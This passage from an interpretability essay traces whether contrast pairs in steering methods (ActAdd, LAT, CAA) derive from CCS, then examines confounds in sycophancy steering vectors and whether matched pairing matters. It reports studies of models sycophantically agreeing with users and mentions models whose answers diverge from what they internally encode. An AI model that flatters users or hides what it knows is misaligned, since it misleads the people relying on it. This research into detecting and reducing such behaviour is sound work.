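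They made another vector by comparing a maze with and without an extended path to its top-right corner. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, while subtracting it had little effect. Both vectors also worked in other mazes, and the team could use them together.

The two mazes form a contrast pair in the strictest sense, since they differ only in the cheese. But the network processes images of mazes, not language, so neither maze is a true or false statement. The main idea of CCS, that opposite answers should get opposite scores, has no role here.

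The team announced ActAdd in a forum post in May 2023, after trying the same kind of subtraction on GPT-2-XL. Its review of related work covers the maze experiments, word vectors, the image generators and the steering vectors of Subramani and colleagues, but not CCS. The team claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations without using optimisation to find those vectors. The team thought this mattered for understanding models as well as for convenience, because if plain subtraction produces a vector that works, the model must already represent some features roughly as directions.

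Readers argued in the comments about how new this was. One complained that the post hardly discussed *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco and colleagues, December 2022). That method fine-tunes a model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and adds or subtracts the difference to change what a model does. The reader had missed part of the post's review of related work because of its formatting, but still wanted an experimental comparison of the two methods. Turner expanded the review and replied that ActAdd changes activations instead of weights and needs no fine-tuning.

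Another reader thought the differences were minor, because all such methods find a direction, by training or by averaging, and then shift a model's weights or activations along it. In this reader's view, the ActAdd team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, and people who follow AI alignment might wrongly think the whole approach was new.

These two critics were looking for earlier work that the post had neglected. They named arithmetic on weights, image models, controlled text generation, and experiments that shift activations along directions found by probes. Neither mentioned CCS, although it had appeared only five months earlier and also finds such directions. CCS could still have influenced the post, but these well-informed readers, who suspected it had left out a source, pointed to other work.

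### How the later papers cite the original

The ActAdd paper followed in August 2023, and Turner and colleagues later revised it. In their discussion, they cite the CCS paper and four other works for the view that directions in activation space represent features that help cause what a model writes. This citation is slightly odd, because Burns and colleagues read activations without changing them and so did not test what causes a model's output.

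Turner and colleagues point to different work for the prompt pairs. Their table sorts earlier methods by how each obtains its vector and whether it changes weights or activations. The only methods listed under differences between prompt pairs are ActAdd and a method that Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023 to make models more truthful. The absence of CCS is weak evidence, because CCS doesn't change the model and so could not have appeared in the table.

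Zou and colleagues, who introduced LAT, credit the CCS paper with finding representations of truthfulness and showing that models often encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. They also use CCS as a baseline. On six datasets, with the same DeBERTa model, LAT averaged 82% accuracy and CCS 69%. The gap was largest on COPA, where LAT scored 90% and CCS 61%, and smallest, at 2 points, on a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from the original paper. LAT used different prompts and read the activation at a word naming the concept, so the comparison doesn't show how much pairing contributed to either method.

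Zou and colleagues cite nobody for the pairing step. They write that in their own experiments, pairing activations and applying PCA to the differences gave a better direction. In their review of earlier work, they associate difference vectors with ActAdd, which they describe as the culmination of a series of posts that began with the mazes. They say they are building on "this line of work", but the same paragraph also mentions the CCS paper, so the phrase may cover both.

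Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced CAA, do not cite the CCS paper. They describe CAA as similar to ActAdd, and Turner is an author of both papers, so the link between CAA and ActAdd is the best documented among the later methods. An indirect link to CCS is still possible, because they discuss both ActAdd and the work of Zou and colleagues, and the papers on both cite CCS.

A citation for a specific step is good evidence that the step came from the cited work. A citation for something else shows only that the researchers knew about the work by the time they wrote their paper. Turner's team, for example, may not have known about the work they cited when they subtracted one maze from another. A missing citation is even weaker evidence about where a step came from. Zou and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper only for its findings on gender bias, even though it had applied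 PCA to paired differences seven years earlier. If the lack of a citation for the pairing step proved that LAT owed nothing to CCS, it would also prove that LAT owed nothing to this earlier use of PCA.

### The order of events

The dates don't fit the account that CCS failed and other researchers then rescued contrast pairs.

| Date | Work | Mention of the CCS paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CCS | |
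| May 2023 | ActAdd, forum post | None in the review of related work |
| August 2023 | ActAdd, paper (later revised) | Cited for directions in activation space |
| October 2023 | Representation engineering, including LAT | Cited for representations of truthfulness and as a baseline |
| December 2023 | CAA | None in the reference list |
| December 2023, after CAA | Proof by Farquhar and colleagues that the CCS loss can fit any yes-no feature | The main subject |

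All three of the later methods were public before Farquhar and colleagues released the paper that did the most to discredit CCS. Some criticism had come earlier. For example, a researcher had argued by 31 May 2023 that the pairs mattered much more than the loss, but the ActAdd post was already out by then. Zou and colleagues still treated CCS as a serious competitor in October. None of the three groups presented its method as a repair of CCS.

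CCS cannot have inspired the word vectors of 2013, and the proofs of December 2023 cannot have led to the invention of CAA. CCS could have influenced the maze vectors, ActAdd, LAT or CAA, which all came after it, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

The order also weakens the claim that later work vindicated CCS. Turner's team developed ActAdd by extending its work on mazes. If the team had instead kept the pairs because it thought the loss was at fault, ActAdd's success would have tested that diagnosis. As it is, the success shows that subtracting activations is useful for steering, which the team would have had reason to expect even if nobody had proposed CCS.

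### What the loss had promised

The argument that the credit is borrowed rests on what contrast pairs can do, as well as on dates and citations. CCS attracted interest because it was meant to find what a model knows without relying on what people believe. Contrast pairs cannot do this alone, because the two texts in a pair differ in other ways besides truth. CCS relied on its loss, which needed no human judgement, to separate truth from those other differences.

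For this reason, one forum reviewer of the May 2023 argument for the pairs had thought that most of the promise of CCS lay in its loss. But PCA, which doesn't use that loss, was nearly as accurate as CCS on the same pairs, so researchers could do without the loss.

Unlike CCS, CAA relies on human labels. This works well for slang or flattery, which people can recognise. In the guarded diamond example, people fooled by the footage would supply the wrong labels, and the averaged vector would have the problem that CCS was supposed to solve. CAA therefore shares CCS's comparison of contrasting inputs, which was already an old technique in 2022, but not its more original attempt to do without human judgement.

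The pairs also serve a different purpose in ActAdd. The consistency condition in CCS only makes sense if the two texts give opposite answers. ActAdd doesn't need an opposite, and Turner's team subtracted a second prompt mainly because this seemed to do less damage to the model's abilities. A reader of the May 2023 post, who doubted that the second prompt was needed, compared outputs from "Love" alone and "Love" minus "Hate" without knowing which was which. The reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for pairing came from early tests with other prompts and that there was no experiment to cite. This was one person's informal trial, but it suggests that the opposite prompt in ActAdd was a practical aid and not always necessary.

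The argument from purpose is weaker for LAT. Zou and colleagues no longer used the CCS loss, but they shared some of the hope behind it. They mostly used unlabelled texts to find directions for concepts. As the CCS paper might have done, they argued that unlabelled texts avoid the biases of human annotators, which matters "when trying to extract *superhuman* representations".

### Influence without a citation

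Researchers can pick up an idea from a paper without citing it, or forget where they found it. The people who developed the later methods had many opportunities to pick up this one. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the representation-engineering paper with Zou, worked at EleutherAI, a research group that worked on extending CCS. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the diamond and the vault, commented on an early draft of the ActAdd paper.

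CAA's reference list contains a closer connection. Collin Burns appears there once, as an author of MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Panickssery and colleagues used to check for side effects. He created it before CCS existed, with Jacob Steinhardt, another inventor of CCS, and five future authors of the representation-engineering paper: Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart, Mantas Mazeika and Dawn Song. These ties make it very likely that Zou's group knew CCS well, which its citations confirm, but they don't show that the group learned to pair activations from CCS.

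The term "contrast pair" may have spread from CCS, although it is also an obvious name for two contrasting texts. Burns and colleagues had used it for their opposite answers. In May 2023, Turner's team wrote of "paired, counterbalanced" additions, but in the ActAdd paper they call "Love" and "Hate" a "contrast pair", and Panickssery and colleagues use the term too. Even if the name came from CCS, Turner's team had been subtracting activations before adopting it.

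CCS may have had a broader effect by making the technique familiar. Critics of the ActAdd post worried that its readers didn't know the research on image generators. If they were right, many people in AI alignment would not have learned about vector arithmetic from that research. CCS had shown them that comparing a language model's activations on two nearly identical texts could reveal something its answers did not. This could have made them quicker to try ActAdd or take it seriously, even if its inventors did not draw on CCS. Such an effect is plausible but very hard to confirm, because it would leave hardly any trace in reference lists. Dated research notes or the recollections of the people involved would be better evidence.

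The older work also leaves a gap that CCS partly fills. Mikolov and Bolukbasi compared single words, White compared groups of pictures, and Subramani's team found its vectors by optimisation. Of the predecessors described here, only CCS subtracted a language model's activations on two whole texts that differ in one respect. ActAdd's inventors reached this step through their own work on mazes, and CAA followed from ActAdd.

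Among the later methods, the case for a debt to CCS is strongest for LAT. Burns and colleagues had already applied PCA to the differences within pairs of texts. Zou and colleagues knew that paper well enough to copy its accuracy figures, and ten months after it appeared they presented pairing followed by PCA as their own finding. They may have arrived at it independently, since PCA is a standard tool and ActAdd had already drawn attention to differences. But the procedure was in a paper they had read, so a debt to CCS is at least as likely as independent discovery.

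## The case that the pairs carried their fault with them

Later methods that use contrast pairs may share the weakness of contrast-consistent search (CCS), whether or not researchers took the pairs from it. CCS failed because the two sides of its pairs differed in more than truth. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from the same kind of difference vector, so steering may have the same problem.

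### Distractors that follow the label

In the toy example, adding "Banana" or "Shed" to questions at random made CCS fail, but the effect cancelled out in CAA's average. If "Banana" instead followed every question whose right answer is Yes, and "Shed" every question whose right answer is No, the three coordinates would still represent the answer word, truth and the distractor.

| Question | Right answer | Added word | Right minus wrong |
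|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | (2, 1, 3) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | Banana | (2, 1, 3) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | Shed | (−2, 1, 3) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | Shed | (−2, 1, 3) |
| **Average** | | | **(0, 1, 3)** |

The answer word still cancels, but the distractor now has the same sign in every row and ends up three times as large as truth.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. If a share q of the questions carry the matching word, the average along the distractor is

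3q − 3(1 − q) = 3(2q − 1)

| Questions with the matching word | Average difference vector |
|---|---|
| 50% | (0, 1, 0) |
| 67% | (0, 1, 1) |
| 75% | (0, 1, 1.5) |
| 100% | (0, 1, 3) |

The distractor is as strong as truth once two-thirds of the questions contain the matching word. Labels therefore protect CAA only against distractors unrelated to the label, as in the banana experiment.

As a probe, the vector (0, 1, 3) would work perfectly on questions like these but fail if the words swapped places. The true text "Are cats mammals? Yes. Shed" would score 0.5 + 3 × (−1.5) = −4, and its false partner would score +4. The fault would be harder to detect if the vector were used for steering. It still contains the whole truth signal, so it might well pass a test that measured only truthfulness.

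Pairs like this are easy to write by accident. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for formality, with one prompt asking for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The requests also differ in medium, reader and probably length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that less obvious imbalances may remain even after researchers balance the data.

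### A vector that changed only the answer

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied an extreme case. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" every time, so its successes were all entailments and its failures were all 4,957 contradictions.

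Yuan and Vlachos made a steering vector from the difference between the average activations on successes and failures. When they applied it only to the questions about contradictions, accuracy on them rose from zero to 100%. They then applied it to 500 entailment questions of a kind that the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model now wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. The earlier gain therefore didn't show that the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

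Two further tests suggest that the vector affected only the choice of answer. Raising the model's output score for the word "contradiction" by a fixed amount worked just as well. The vector also had its full effect when added only at the final answer, and none when added while the model wrote out its reasoning. A vector from principal component analysis (PCA) had a similar effect, lowering accuracy on the entailment questions to 44.2%.

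These vectors came from separate groups of successes and failures, not matched pairs, and the confound was as strong as it could be. Yuan and Vlachos argue that the same confound will arise in any two-answer task where a model's failures fall mainly on one answer. They suggest balancing the answers within each group, but that requires a few successes on contradictions, and this model had none.

### Sycophancy and agreement

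In work on sycophancy, the likely distractor is agreement. The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* built a vector from 5,000 pairs in which users described themselves and their opinions before asking a question. The sycophantic answer agreed with the user and the other answer disagreed. The questions were matters of opinion, so none of the pairs showed agreement with a user who was plainly right.

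Subtracting the vector made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA. The author took this as a sign that flattering opinions and repeating misconceptions have a common cause. One reader asked whether the steered model would give conservatives and liberals the same answer or contradict them both. Another suspected that the vector changed how much the model used the earlier part of the prompt, which contained the personal details. The author thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed towards words such as "sycophancy" and "agree" and away from "truth" and "honesty". But a vector for agreement in general would also point towards "agree", so this didn't answer the first reader's question.

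There is now more evidence that such vectors can make models contrarian. In one example from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a model steered away from sycophancy would not affirm a mathematical statement and said it lacked the ability to "disagree or disagree" with it. The paper calls this a "partly pathological over-correction".

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured the problem by testing both sides of 25 topics on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, one user thought the Earth was flat and another thought it was round. The prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and asked it to answer YES or NO. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with both sides. It agreed, for instance, both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Testing only one side could have been misleading, because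 the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite view, so it seems to have had a stable preference rather than sycophancy on that topic.

Buchan then subtracted the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed, and steered with the result. Steering cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics from 93% to about 10%, a relative drop of 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the moon landing was real, also fell, by 14% to 20% depending on the comparison. A test that used only false factual statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

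The vector affected sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement, so it was not simply a push towards NO. But this depended on the prompt. When Buchan removed the friendly role, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics, which left almost no sycophancy to remove. Yet the same vector at half strength lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% under the friendly prompt.

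The model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement along mostly different directions, but the steering vector overlapped with both about equally. This may be because the labels recorded only whether the model agreed. Buchan's vector also came from unmatched trials, and the result comes from one model. On Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small an effect for a useful test of side effects.

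### Separating the two kinds of agreement

Better labels can remove this confound. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic and simple facts that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply accepted it. Accepting a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 counted as sycophantic agreement, while accepting that it equals 6 counted as genuine agreement. They made a difference-of-means vector for each kind of agreement.

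In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two vectors were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Steering with the sycophantic vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in any other measured behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The corresponding figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B were 7.1 and 0.6. The vector was less selective on a harder test based on TruthfulQA, but still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours.

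Buchan's main results came from layer 8 of 32, where the two kinds of agreement may not yet have separated. However, Buchan also saw the side effect at layer 16, so the choice of layer is probably not the whole explanation. The labels are a more likely explanation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled whether the user was right and Buchan's vector did not use that information.

These results weaken the claim that a difference of means cannot isolate sycophancy. They also show that isolating it requires knowing the right answer, since nobody can otherwise label agreement as sycophantic or genuine. CCS was supposed to work where people lack that knowledge.

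Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why cruder vectors often seem to work. They cite Nora Belrose's result that a difference of means overlaps with every admissible linear encoding of a concept, even if the labels mix several things. A crude sycophancy vector can therefore reduce flattery, false agreement and honest agreement at once.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested CAA itself for this side effect. They made a vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs and used it to steer Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy. The steered model still gave the correct fact for all eight true and all eight false claims they tried. This counts against the view that CAA's sycophancy vectors always damage honest agreement, but 16 claims is a small sample. The AI grader also checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the reply, so the model could have passed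 while needlessly saying it disagreed.

In their main experiment, Kelkar and colleagues compared CAA with ready-made vectors for three critical roles: a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. These vectors, made without sycophancy labels, achieved on average 68% of CAA's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen, although they were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector. A lower sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of what a vector represents, just as high accuracy did not single out one CCS probe in Roger's experiments. On Qwen, even random vectors of the same size reduced sycophancy on average, so part of CAA's effect may have come from simply disturbing the model.

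### Graded examples

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing two-sided pairs with examples at seven levels of sycophancy. They started with a neutral reply to each prompt, then had a model rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction.

Next, they ran the replies through Llama 3.1 8B and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They kept only the features whose average strength rose or held steady at every step towards sycophancy, or at every step away from it. A feature that appeared at only one level was probably incidental. To steer the model, they set the selected sycophancy features to zero or pushed them in the opposite direction.

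Bohacek and colleagues scored the steered model on 50 scenarios by how often its replies showed three signs of sycophancy, including validating the user and accepting the user's framing. Lower scores are better. Their best version scored 0.33, as did an instruction in the prompt. Persona vectors scored 0.43, and features chosen from ordinary two-sided pairs scored 0.45 or 0.47, depending on how they were applied.

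Graded examples can exclude distractors that appear inconsistently, but they would keep one that grows steadily with sycophancy. Positive sentiment, for instance, rose with sycophancy in the rewritten replies. The three signs also don't measure whether the model still agrees with users who are right, so the improvement over ordinary pairs doesn't show that the method avoids the side effect Buchan found.

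### Variation from one input to the next

Average results can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. In every dataset, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and in several datasets it did so on almost half.

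Dependence on the answer letter and a similar dependence on Yes or No accounted for some of this variation, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced both when making the vectors. Balancing should cancel the letter's effect only if the letter contributes equal and opposite amounts in the two orders. Suppose it adds 3 to the difference vector when the target answer is A and −2 when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the letter still adds (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 to the average. Unequal contributions are only one possible explanation, and much of the variation had no clear connection with letters or answer words.

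Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts tended to work with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but on average they worked less well than before. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

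The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the examples matter more than the model. But distractors may not be the only problem with the examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 of these behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activations for the two sides of the pairs overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun's explanation is that many behaviours don't correspond closely to a single direction. If so, even perfect pairs would not produce a reliable vector for those behaviours.

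Braun also found that different prompt formats produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour, which suggests that a vector partly reflects the format of its examples.

With too few examples, a vector can also pick up differences that exist only by chance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer after the user objects. They compared cases in which the same model abandoned or kept its correct answer to the same question, so differences in topic could not confound the comparison.

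In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction separated the two outcomes with an AUC of 0.81, but the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance, on questions not used to compute the direction. With 1,536 numbers per activation and so few cases, a difference of means can separate even randomly labelled cases, because each case helps determine its own group's average. With more data, the best AUC on held-out questions was still only 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure detected whether the user had objected with an AUC of 1.0, so it could find a direction when a clear one existed.

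### Difference of means and LAT on 500 concepts

Judging by the toy example, distractors unrelated to the label should harm PCA more than a difference of means. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a large comparison, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. The paper's version of linear artificial tomography (LAT) paired activations at random and applied PCA to the differences.

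| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |

The gap in detection fits the prediction. But this version of LAT lacked the templates that Zou and colleagues used to make the model focus on the concept, so the result is better evidence about the calculation than about LAT as they designed it.

A high detection score doesn't prove that the difference of means was free of distractors. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that expressed a concept and the Gemma models wrote the others, so writing style differed along with the label. The test also included harder texts by GPT-4o mini that used related words in a different sense, which would have made style a less useful clue. A classifier that used only word counts still reached 0.914.

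The steering score combines how well a reply expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads as fluent text. The difference of means scored 0.239 out of 2, while prompting the model scored 0.894.

### What tests of behaviour can reveal

A defender of steering can reply that its mistakes are easier to find than those of CCS. If CCS finds the wrong direction on questions that nobody can answer, its scores may still look normal, but people can see the effect of a wrong steering vector in what the model writes. Buchan exposed the side effect by adding the opposite statement on each topic, and Yuan and Vlachos needed only 500 questions that the model could already answer.

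This advantage depends on researchers testing for the right distractor. Yuan and Vlachos's vector achieved 100% accuracy on the questions it was meant to fix, and Buchan's would have passed a test that measured only sycophancy. The reader who asked in 2023 about conservatives and liberals had already proposed much the same test as Buchan's. Some researchers now check for such confounds in their experiments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, tries to separate sycophancy from a general tendency to answer "Agree" by reversing the order of the options and steering only parts of the text.

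The advantage also shrinks when people don't know the right answer. If a model becomes less likely to agree that the Earth is round, that is clearly a fault. But if nobody knows whether a user's claim is true, reading the replies won't show whether the model agrees less because it flatters less or because it is less honest.

The reply does not cover difference vectors used as probes either. A probe does not change the model's behaviour, so researchers have no altered outputs to inspect and can check the probe's scores only against cases whose labels they already know.

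## Whether the pairing itself does the work

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses matched pairs of texts, which contain the same question and differ only in the answer. The later methods might work because of this matching, or merely because they compare one group of texts with another. If unmatched groups work as well, the later methods' success is weak evidence for the value of CCS.

### Shuffling the partners

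Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages difference vectors. Call the activation on the side that shows the behaviour aᵢ and the activation on the other side bᵢ. The average over N pairs is

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ − (1/N) Σ bᵢ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which a is paired with which b, so shuffling the partners at random gives exactly the same steering vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the vector in both forms. *AutoLexSteer* notes that the two forms are equivalent, but subtracts pair by pair so that researchers can inspect the quality of each pair.

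*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) warns that people often use "difference of means" for methods that compute something else. One is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within pairs, so its result can change when the texts are paired differently. In the toy example, coordinate 1 is the answer word and coordinate 2 is truth. The table shows each true text minus a false text, first from the same question and then from another question with the same answer word.

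| True text | Minus the false answer to the same question | Minus a false text with the same answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is grass green? Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? No | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **Average** | **(0, 1)** | **(0, 1)** |

CAA finds truth with either pairing. LAT reverses every other difference before applying PCA, so with matched questions it finds the answer word, which has a variance of 4, compared with 1 for truth. With the new partners, the answer word cancels out and LAT finds truth.

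Shuffling the pairs would ruin CCS, because two texts from random questions are both true or both false about half the time, and the consistency condition would no longer identify truth. CCS therefore depends on knowing which texts belong together, information that CAA never uses.

### Why matching helps when examples are few

Shuffling leaves the same questions on both sides, so the effects of their topics still cancel in CAA's average. If a researcher instead draws the two sides independently, one side may contain more questions about animals and the other more about arithmetic, and the resulting vector will include some of that difference.

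Suppose that, along some coordinate, the activations on each side have a variance of 1. Texts that share a question tend to have similar activations, so suppose the correlation between partners is 0.9. By the rule for the variance of a difference, this gives

matched: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2

unmatched: 1 + 1 − 0 = 2

The standard error, the typical error in the average, is the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of pairs. A researcher needs ten times as many unmatched pairs as matched pairs to reach the same standard error. The table shows how many pairs give a standard error of 0.1.

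| Correlation between partners | Variance of matched differences | Matched pairs needed | Unmatched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | 200 |

This advantage matters most for activation addition (ActAdd), which uses one pair. With a correlation of 0.9, a single matched pair has a standard error of 0.45, and a single unmatched pair has one of 1.41. If the intended feature contributes 1 to the difference, the noise in an unmatched pair could easily be larger. With 290 pairs, the fewest used for any of the original CAA vectors, the standard errors are only 0.03 and 0.08. Matching still helps, but CAA could probably work without it.

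Matching also increases some kinds of noise. Partners that answer the same question always end in opposite words, so their correlation along the answer-word coordinate is −1 and the variance of their difference is 4 instead of 2. CAA has to balance the answers to cancel this noise.

### Random pairs in LAT

Zou and colleagues tested LAT with random, unlabelled pairs on five question-answering benchmarks, using labels only to choose the layer and the sign. LAT's average accuracy across three sizes of Llama 2 was higher than that of few-shot prompting (giving the model worked examples) on every benchmark, by 0.8 to 14.1 percentage points.

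Random pairing shouldn't change what PCA finds, even though this result may seem to show that any pairing helps. If two activations are independent draws from the same collection, their difference has twice the variance of a single activation along every direction. Doubling every variance leaves the order of the directions unchanged, so with enough data PCA returns the same direction as it would without pairs.

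The next table compares four ways of preparing the data. Half the texts are true and have a truth coordinate of +0.5, and the other half are false and have a coordinate of −0.5. Topic has a variance of 1 across single texts and a correlation of 0.9 between matched texts.

| Input to PCA | Variance of truth | Variance of topic | PCA finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single activations | 0.25 | 1 | Topic |
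| Differences between random texts | 0.5 | 2 | Topic |
| True minus false, different questions | 1 | 2 | Topic |
| True minus false, same question | 1 | 0.2 | Truth |

(For the last two rows, the researcher reverses half the differences, as LAT does.)

Labels help by ensuring that every pair contains one true and one false text, and matching helps by removing most of the variation in topic. Matching could therefore matter much more to LAT than to CAA. Two observations by Zou and colleagues fit the table. They report that pairing is particularly useful when the two texts differ only in the target concept, and they found that directions for the concept of power generalised better when they used labelled rankings to pair scenarios that differed more in power.

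When random pairs work, something other than the pairing must make the intended concept vary most. The most likely cause is LAT's template, which prompts the model about the concept. In one experiment on how pleasant situations are, Zou and colleagues applied PCA to the activations without pairing them, and the first component still accounted for most of the variance.

They also noticed that shuffling the pairs before subtracting increased the variance that the PCA directions captured. Their description could mean that they changed which texts were paired or which text in each pair came first. Reordering the texts within pairs would reverse some of the differences, which gives PCA more variation to find. Capturing more variance doesn't necessarily make a direction more accurate, because the extra variance could come from a feature other than the one being sought.

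### A dispute about learning from few examples

Alex Turner, who had helped develop ActAdd and CAA, and Ryan Greenblatt argued about the value of matching under one of the 2023 posts on steering models away from sycophancy. Comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* identify both and quote the start of their disagreement, which was about fine-tuning. Turner was impressed that steering seemed to reduce sycophancy beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Greenblatt asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same, since Meta had probably not trained against obvious sycophancy.

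Greenblatt at first expected steering to learn about as much as normal training from a given number of examples, because the sycophancy vector was an average over a whole dataset. Greenblatt then withdrew this argument because the dataset consisted of contrast pairs, which usually allow a method to learn more from each example. Steering might therefore have an advantage, but direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, might share it.

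Turner replied that work by Liu et al. was evidence against the pairs being crucial. Liu and colleagues had included an unmatched condition, in which they drew the positive and negative examples independently. Turner added that even this condition seemed to need less data than prompting or fine-tuning. This persuaded Greenblatt that contrast pairs were not the main source of the benefit, at least in some cases. In a later summary of the debate, Greenblatt still considered pairs useful for reducing variance, but thought they might not matter much.

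The paper was almost certainly *In-context vectors* by Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou (2023), which Turner's post cites in the same argument about data. Its method resembles both LAT and CAA. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups it with CAA among methods that average the differences between positive and negative demonstrations or take their principal direction. Liu and colleagues take the principal direction, so their unmatched condition is a more demanding test than it would be for CAA. With enough examples, removing the matching cannot change a mean difference much, but it could completely change a principal direction.

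The result is therefore evidence that matching is not always necessary. But it comes from tasks such as making text less toxic or changing its style, where the two groups of examples may differ strongly enough for PCA to find the right direction without matched pairs. The difference between true and false statements may be less prominent, as the failures of CCS suggest. Greenblatt and Turner were also discussing how much data steering needs, and a vector that needs little data can still contain an unintended feature.

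### Steering without matched texts

The subtraction may matter more than the choice of a partner for each example. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors by taking the average activation on texts that show the desired behaviour and subtracting the average activation on a sample of general text. They didn't need texts that show the opposite behaviour, paired or unpaired.

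Their reason for subtracting is that a language model's activations are usually offset from zero in a consistent direction. They write each activation in the target set as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the target feature, αᵢ is its strength in example i, b is the offset common to all text, and vᵢ is whatever is specific to example i. Averaging many examples removes most of vᵢ but leaves b. The average over general text is roughly b, so subtracting it leaves approximately αf, where α is the average strength.

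The offset can hide the feature almost completely. Jorgensen and colleagues made vectors from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and checked which words each vector pointed towards in GPT-2 XL. Before they subtracted the offset, all three vectors pointed towards the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Afterwards, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector towards "victorious" and "triumph".

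Another experiment compared mean-centring with ActAdd on GPT-2 Small, which had to continue toxic comments. A mean-centred vector from loving texts produced more positive and less toxic continuations than ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The same texts worked less well without mean-centring. The comparison with ActAdd doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because mean-centring used a whole dataset and ActAdd used two words.

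In another experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues made vectors meant to cause GPT-J to carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer, mean-centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain on capitals and English-to-French translation. It did not help at every layer. They suggest that ActAdd and LAT may work partly because subtracting one activation from another removes the same offset that mean-centring does. If so, a matched opposite is only one of several things a researcher could subtract.

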